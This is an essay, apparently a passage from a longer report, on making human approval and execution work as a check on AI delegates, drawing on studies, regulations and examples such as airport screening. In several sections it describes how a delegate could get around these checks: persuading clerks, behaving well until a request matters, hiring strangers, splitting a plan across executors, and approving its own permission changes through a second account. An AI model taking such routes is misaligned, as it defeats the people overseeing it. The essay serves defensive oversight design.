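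AI systems can already shift people's opinions in conversation, but persuading a bank clerk to break a rule she could lose her job for breaking is probably harder than changing her mind about a political question. Her employer can also avoid the conversation by having the delegate submit each payment request as a form with fixed fields and telling her to direct any questions to a colleague. This removes most of the delegate's opportunities to persuade her, but it also prevents the delegate from explaining an unusual decision that happens to be right, so she would have to refuse some good requests that a short explanation would have justified.

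The delegate may not even need to persuade the executor of anything false. If it has been right 5,000 times in a row, she has an excellent reason to trust it the next time. An untrustworthy system that understood this could behave well until it had a request that mattered.

### Hiring someone else

A delegate that can't persuade the executor might look for another person. *If Anyone Builds It* mentions an OpenAI model that devised a way to get a human to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. RentAHuman, a website launched in 2026, lets AI agents hire people for jobs in the physical world.

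The existence of such a site doesn't show that people would do something harmful for an agent. But an agent that can ask many strangers needs only one to agree. If 99 out of 100 people would refuse a suspicious job and the agent asks 1,000 of them, the chance that they all refuse is less than 1 in 20,000. Many of them may not find the job suspicious, since collecting a parcel or renting a storage unit is usually innocent, and they may not know that they are working for a machine.

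For some acts, it is easy to stop an AI delegate from getting around the rule by hiring a stranger to carry out its decision. A bank accepts payment instructions only from the people named in the manufacturer's mandate, so the stranger couldn't make a payment. Courts and land registries could check identities in the same way. The rule has to say who may execute a decision, and the delegate must have no part in choosing, paying or promoting that person.

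No institution checks who is posting a letter or buying a chemical in a shop, or whether they have a mandate, because anybody can do these things. The best protection against a delegate hiring strangers for such acts may be its lack of money, since most strangers want to be paid. If a human has to make every payment, the delegate also needs a human to hire help, although it could hide the fee in a request for something ordinary.

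### A plan in ten pieces

A delegate can also keep the authorised executors but show each of them only part of the plan. Suppose someone who understood the whole plan would have a 50% chance of refusing to take part, and someone who saw only a tenth of it would have a 1% chance. If ten executors each saw a different tenth, the chance that at least one would refuse would be only about 10%.

Zhao and colleagues describe the same problem in software. An agent permitted to read an internal database, summarise what it finds and write a report could leak secrets by doing all three in sequence. Their design labels each piece of data with its source. If information from the database were about to leave the company, the system could block it or require a human to confirm the transfer, however many permitted steps came before.

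Labels work well for information because software can follow a file from one place to another. Purposes are harder to label because a delegate could order fertiliser through one executor and rent a van through another without any data passing between the two tasks.

An organisation could instead require the delegate to attach its whole plan to every request, and have one person read it. That would lose some efficiency, since part of the reason for having several executors was to divide the work among specialists. It would also work only if the delegate disclosed the plan honestly and the reader could understand it, which may be impossible if the delegate knows far more than she does.

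### Good decisions blocked

Executors will also refuse some good decisions. Suppose a delegate makes 10,000 decisions, of which 100 are bad. If the executors refuse 5% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones, they block 495 good decisions and 20 bad ones. Even before counting salaries, the rule is worth having only if carrying out a bad decision does more than about 25 times as much harm as blocking a good one.

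That is a reasonable bet if the bad decision would destroy a company's records and the blocked one would delay an order by a day, but a poor one if both would be about equally harmful. If the delegate improves until only ten decisions in 10,000 are bad, the executors stop two of them and block about 500 good ones, so a bad decision would have to be about 250 times as harmful as a blocked good one to justify the rule. The case for the rule weakens as the delegate becomes more reliable, except where one failure could be catastrophic or where people suspect that the delegate is behaving well only until it gets an opportunity to misbehave.

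Delay is most harmful in an emergency. A delegate that protects a hospital's computers might see an intruder copying 5,000 patient records a minute. If an executor has to disconnect the server and takes ten minutes to arrive, the intruder copies another 50,000 records.

The hospital could let the delegate disconnect the server by itself but require a human to reconnect it. Similarly, the Air Force gives a launch centre operating alone the code to block a launch but not the codes to start one. But stopping isn't always safe. Disconnecting the server may prevent a doctor from seeing that a patient is allergic to penicillin. The hospital could have the server reconnect automatically after 15 minutes unless a person confirms the decision.

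A general exception for emergencies would be much riskier. If the delegate decides what counts as an emergency, it can bypass the rule whenever it wrongly concludes that there is one, and an attacker can exploit this by faking the warning signs. An organisation would do better to list the permitted emergency actions beforehand and keep the list short.

### Which acts should need human hands?

The rule could cover every consequential act, only irreversible acts, only uses of force and law such as arrests and evictions, or only changes to the delegate's own powers. Suppose that one act in 100 by the government's 30,000 agents is irreversible, one in 10,000 involves force or law, and one in 10,000 changes an agent's powers. Under the narrower rules, executors would have far fewer acts to review and could spend 30 minutes on each instead of three.

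| Scope of the rule | Acts an hour | Executors busy at any moment | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every consequential act | 30,000 | 1,500 | People stop reading the requests |
| Irreversible acts | 300 | 150 | Many reversible acts can add up to permanent damage |
| Uses of force and law | 3 | 1 or 2 | Serious harm through ordinary business |
| Changes to the delegate's own powers | 3 | 1 or 2 | Abuse of the powers it already has |

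Requiring a human to carry out every act is probably not the safest rule. Executors would have to handle thousands of harmless requests and could miss a dangerous one among them, and the organisation would have a strong reason to hurry them. The rule might suit a new delegate for its first month, as Karnofsky suggested for data collection, while people learn which steps work.

Limiting the rule to irreversible acts fits its purpose, since people can correct most other mistakes afterwards. But it is hard to decide which acts are irreversible. A company can restore a deleted file from a backup, but not if the delegate has already deleted the backup. Sending an email is routine, but a company can't take back one that reveals a secret. If the delegate classifies its own acts, it can mistake an irreversible act for a reversible one and carry it out unchecked, so people need to draw up the categories.

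Uses of force and law are easier to recognise. Governments already handle many of them slowly, with warrants and hearings, so another half hour would seldom matter. The same human executor can also restrain a ruler who gives the delegate an abusive order, in addition to any refusal its developers have built in. Defence against a sudden attack needs an exception. Warships already carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would react too slowly.

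The case for human execution is strongest for changes to the delegate's own powers, because a delegate that can widen its permissions can remove every other limit on it. These changes are rare, and it is hard to think of an emergency that would justify one. AgenticOS doesn't let agents expand their own capabilities while they run. Under mandated human execution, only a person using credentials the delegate has never held could grant it a new account or a higher spending limit.

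That person should expect the delegate to make a good case for being allowed to act. *Tools want to become agents* argues that if someone asks an advisory AI for the best way to reach a goal with the resources available, the best plan may well use the AI itself, because it is their most capable resource. An honest adviser might therefore keep recommending that its owners let it act, and on efficiency alone it would often be right.

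The rule would also have to cover indirect ways of gaining power. A delegate could create another agent, write a program that runs after its own permission expires, or pay a contractor who has the access it lacks. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, the agent that approved its own change didn't need anyone to raise its permissions, because it could use a second account.

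## How can human sign-off be kept from becoming a formality?

Organisations can make human approval more useful by asking for it less often, giving approvers better information, and testing whether they catch bad actions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) list more than twenty such measures in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* but do not test them, so much of the evidence has to come from other fields, such as airport screening and the reading of medical images.

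### Fewer and weightier approvals

People can read five requests a day more carefully than 500, so an organisation can reserve approval for acts that would do serious harm or that nobody could undo. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, call this an approval gate. Software blocks forbidden actions outright, allows low-risk ones, and sends everything else to a person. The manufacturer could sort its AI delegate's actions like this:

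| | Little harm if wrong | Serious harm if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | Reordering screws: software allows it | Suspending a supplier: software allows it, and a manager reviews it the same day |
| Hard to undo | Sending a routine email: software allows it to known addresses | Paying $40 million to a new account: a person must approve it |

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated how many actions software should send to a person for approval, using 125 actions by coding agents, most of them deliberately hard to classify. In one version, the simulated reviewer makes no mistakes on her first 25 requests, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each request until she catches only one dangerous action in five. When she had to review everything, 57% of the dangerous actions got through. When the software sent her only 64% of the actions, 42% of the dangerous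 ones got through, including some that the software wrongly allowed without her review.

This result follows from the fatigue that Turan assumed, and the study didn't measure how fast real reviewers tire. If the reviewer never tired, sending her everything would be safest. The simulation shows that an extra request can do harm, but an organisation can't use it to work out how many requests are too many.

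The gate also depends on sorting actions well. Turan had a language model play reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The "pragmatic" reviewer labelled 87 of the 125 actions safe, while the "cautious" one labelled only 45 safe. An organisation therefore has to decide which risks it accepts, and someone other than the AI delegate should write the sorting rule.

Asking for approval too often can also be dangerous, because people switch the requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and automatic approval had contributed to the damage in 80 of them. Review is expensive too. In *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, published in The Business Times, a software executive cites a McKinsey estimate that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable cost of running a bank's customer-service agent.

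### What the approver sees

Approving a whole plan takes one decision instead of dozens, and Claude Code users reject plans far more often than they reject single commands. IMDA, Singapore's media and telecommunications regulator, suggests in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that people should sometimes edit a plan before approving it.

An agent can depart from a plan that a person has approved. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated the plan as a faithful guide to what the agent would do. Plan approval is worth little unless software compares each later step with the plan and requests approval again when they differ. Alternatively, the agent can finish a piece of work and show the person all the changes together. This suits code or a draft contract, which can wait for review, but not payments that have already been sent.

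Approvers also need to see what an action will do. In 31 of the 290 reports of damaged files, the approval request gave the user too little information, for example by showing a command but not its effect on the files. Tencent's coding assistant, one of IMDA's case studies, explains complicated commands in plain language. IMDA's example is an explanation that the assistant is about to back up a database and that the original won't change.

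The plain-English explanation helps a user who can't read the command, but it seems to come from the assistant itself. If the assistant has misunderstood its own command, the explanation will repeat the mistake. *What proof of human presence must mean*, an opinion piece by Gervais, the head of a technology company, recommends that the approval screen take its critical details from the same record that the executing system will enforce. The AI delegate could still argue for a payment, but the amount and account number on the screen would come from the payment instruction.

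Somebody has to build such a screen for every type of action. Such screens work well for payments because the important facts fit into a few fields, but no field can show whether the supplier in a five-year contract will go bankrupt.

### Consent tied to the exact action

An approver may see accurate information and still lose control if the action changes after she agrees to it. European payment rules deal with this by tying her consent to a specific amount and payee.

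Suppose a customer buys a sofa online for €900. Article 5 of the EU's rules on strong customer authentication, which Gervais uses as a precedent for AI agents, requires her bank to tell her the amount and the payee. Her confirmation produces a code that is valid only for those two details, so it shows what she agreed to, whereas a password would show only who she is. If the amount changes to €9,000, or the payee is no longer the shop, the code is void and the payment needs new consent.

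The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank reported in 2024 that card payments with strong authentication had lower fraud rates than those without it. Strong authentication also requires two kinds of proof of identity, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tying the code to the payment. The rule can't protect customers if a fraudster persuades them to pay him.

This kind of consent requires a screen that accurately shows what is being signed. In the Bybit theft, the executives' signatures were tied to one exact transaction, but the web page showed them a different one.

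Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, specify a similar rule for AI agents. The agent must fill in every detail of an action before the software decides whether to permit it. The permission covers only that action and works only once, and any relevant change leads to a refusal or a new decision. In each of 100 trials of a prototype, exactly one of 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same permission succeeded. The researchers work for a security company. They don't claim that the rule makes the human's original instruction wise.

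Tying consent to the exact details of an action increases the number of approval requests. If a hotel's price rises by €2 before the delegate books the room, somebody has to approve the booking again. The approver could instead consent to any hotel on a list for up to €200 a night, and software can still enforce those limits. In Tencent's assistant, how long permission lasts depends on the action. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission for a type of command can last for a whole project, unless a later command looks suspicious.

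### Judging before seeing the recommendation

Approvers can also record their own judgement before they see the machine's output. For example, before he looked at the software's figure, the Citibank approver could have written down how much money should leave the bank.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to reduce the carbohydrates in pictured meals by replacing an ingredient, with suggestions from a simulated AI. Some had to choose before they saw the suggestion, while others had to wait for it or click to request it. As a group, these designs made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions than showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so a company that chooses its software by user satisfaction may reject them.

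Judging first can also make people reject good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. They didn't take longer, though.

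The experiment was small, but it suggests that judging first suits decisions where following bad advice does more harm than ignoring good advice. Judging first also requires an approver who knows enough to judge. If two managers know nothing about the market for parts, their opinion of a supplier won't be a useful check on the delegate's.

IMDA suggests requiring approvers to write a reason before they approve or reject a high-risk action. A busy approver can write the same sentence every time, so someone has to read the reasons occasionally.

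### Workload, rotation and later audits

American rules on cervical smear tests limit how many slides a technician may examine and require some of the work to be rechecked. A technician looks for a few abnormal cells among many normal ones, much as an approver looks for a rare bad action. In the 1980s, newspapers reported that some laboratories were missing cancers while their technicians rushed through slides, and Congress passed a law in 1988 to tighten standards. A technician may examine at most 100 slides a day, and the laboratory must have someone re-examine at least 10% of the cases the technician considers normal, including some chosen at random.

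Random audits are better at finding bad habits than rare bad actions. Suppose an approver approves 1,000 actions, five of which are bad. A random audit of 100 of them has a 59% chance of missing all five. But if she approved half of the 1,000 without opening the file, and the system records which files she opened, the same audit will find about 50 such cases. An audit comes too late to stop a bad action, but it can show that the approver needs more time, more training or a different job.

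Under European airport rules, a screener facing a steady flow of bags normally spends no more than 20 minutes looking at X-ray images, then at least 10 minutes doing something else. Keeping one machine running this way takes one and a half people, although the second can do other work in between.

Such a limit prevents attention from getting worse, but it doesn't guarantee that people were paying attention to begin with. Anthropic's testers, for example, did badly even early in a session.

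Rotating people between tasks can reduce fatigue as well as the risk of collusion. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people sometimes do the underlying work without AI, so they remember how to judge it. They also say approvers shouldn't benefit from the actions they approve. A payments clerk has a reason not to look closely if her bonus depends on speed, or if she can lose her job for refusing a payment.

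### AI as the second checker

An AI checker can read every request at any hour without getting tired, and Anthropic's classifier caught far more dangerous commands than people did. But a checker that resembles the delegate may miss the same problems. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. When two models both got a question wrong on one set of tests, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same developer made more similar mistakes, but the more accurate models erred in similar ways even when different companies had built them.

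The overlap may be different for checking actions than for answering test questions. If it is large, it removes much of the benefit. For example, an AI checker that normally misses 10% of bad actions would miss 55% of those the delegate had failed to recognise, assuming high dependence as defined in the earlier arithmetic.

The number of attempts also matters. IMDA describes how Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company, uses one AI to answer security questionnaires and a second to criticise the answers. The system stops if an answer hasn't passed after three rounds. The criticism can improve an answer, but each round also gives a bad one another chance to pass. If the checker wrongly passes a bad answer 10% of the time, independently in each round, a bad answer has a 27% chance of passing within three rounds.

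Having two AI agents approve each other's actions can also return control to a single party. An administrator who can rewrite both agents' instructions can get both approvals, just as Leeson could tell his settlement staff what to record. Separation of duties would require different people to control the two agents, and neither agent should have the other's credentials.

In some cases, an AI delegate is better paired with a simple program, such as one that compares an account number with an approved list, because the program doesn't make the mistakes a language model does. For higher-risk actions, IMDA recommends considering such fixed rules instead of relying only on instructions to the agent.

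### Current guidance

IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions and for unusual behaviour, and suggests letting users add their own triggers. If nobody is available to approve an action, the system should refuse it. IMDA also suggests tracking how often people override the agent and how quickly they respond. A low override rate can mislead, just as a high approval rate can. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance that employers could use for other purposes.

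An international group of researchers, AI developers and government institutes agreed on similar advice for AI agents in Singapore in 2026. Because people can't approve every step of a long task, the group recommended that organisations require human decisions at defined points, based on how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. It said organisations could relax these requirements as an agent proves reliable.

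Proving reliability is hard when failures are rare. After 5,000 actions without a serious failure, an agent's true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 1,700, at the usual 95% confidence level. That rate may be good enough for ordering screws but not for an action that could bankrupt the company. A good record on small payments is also weak evidence of how the agent would handle a very large one.

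In July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, published a framework called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). It developed the framework with eight companies, including HSBC and Visa, according to PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*. Under the framework, software verifies an agent's identity and checks its action against the institution's rules before the action takes effect, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*. The software then denies, escalates, automatically executes or observes the action, and records the decision in a log that reveals tampering.

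Charltons Quantum's *Singapore*, a law firm's commentary, calls this checkpoint the machine-speed equivalent of four-eyes approval, with code replacing a person's judgement. That fits the automatic decisions, but the escalated ones still need someone capable of judging them.

SAFR isn't binding. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) says it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, although Charltons Quantum predicts that inspectors will eventually ask about it. The separate guidelines on AI risk that MAS issued on 7 October 2026 do set expectations for financial institutions. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026) reports that the part on human control applies from October 2028. MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on whether AI agents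 need more guidance, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026).

### Planted bad actions

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that approvers can stop paying attention long before anything goes visibly wrong. An organisation can detect this sooner by mixing deliberately bad test requests in with the real ones and counting how many the approvers reject.

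Airports test security screeners with software that adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of an ordinary bag, then tells the screener whether she caught it. The airport learns how often she detects the added weapons, and she gets practice at finding something she might otherwise never see.

Rarity makes people more likely to miss things. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in simulated baggage images. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) later found that short periods with many targets and full feedback helped people stay alert to targets after they became rare again. Much of the change came from people being more willing to report a target, so they also raised more false alarms.

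Planted actions might therefore improve approvers' performance as well as measure it, although reading a contract is very different from searching an image. The system must prevent a planted action from taking effect even if someone approves it. Neither the approvers nor the AI delegate should choose the planted actions, which should resemble the mistakes the organisation fears most. Approvers have to treat every suspicious request as real until someone tells them otherwise.

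The main result is the share of planted bad actions that the approvers stop. A small test gives only a rough figure. If they stop 16 of 20, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. If they stop 80 of 100, the range narrows to 71% to 87%. The organisation also has to count the good actions that the approvers refuse.

The same test can show how much a second approver adds. Suppose two approvers each stop 80% of the planted actions when alone, and either can block an action. If their failures are independent, together they should stop 96%. With high dependence, they would stop 88%. If they actually stop 81%, the second approver adds almost nothing, and the organisation should give her different information or use her time elsewhere.

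To compare two designs, an organisation can randomly assign some approvers to judge before they see the recommendation and others to judge afterwards, then give both groups the same planted actions. It should also decide beforehand what share of these actions approvers must stop for a design to be good enough. If its approvers stop only 14%, as Anthropic's testers did, it shouldn't rely on their signatures to prevent anything serious.
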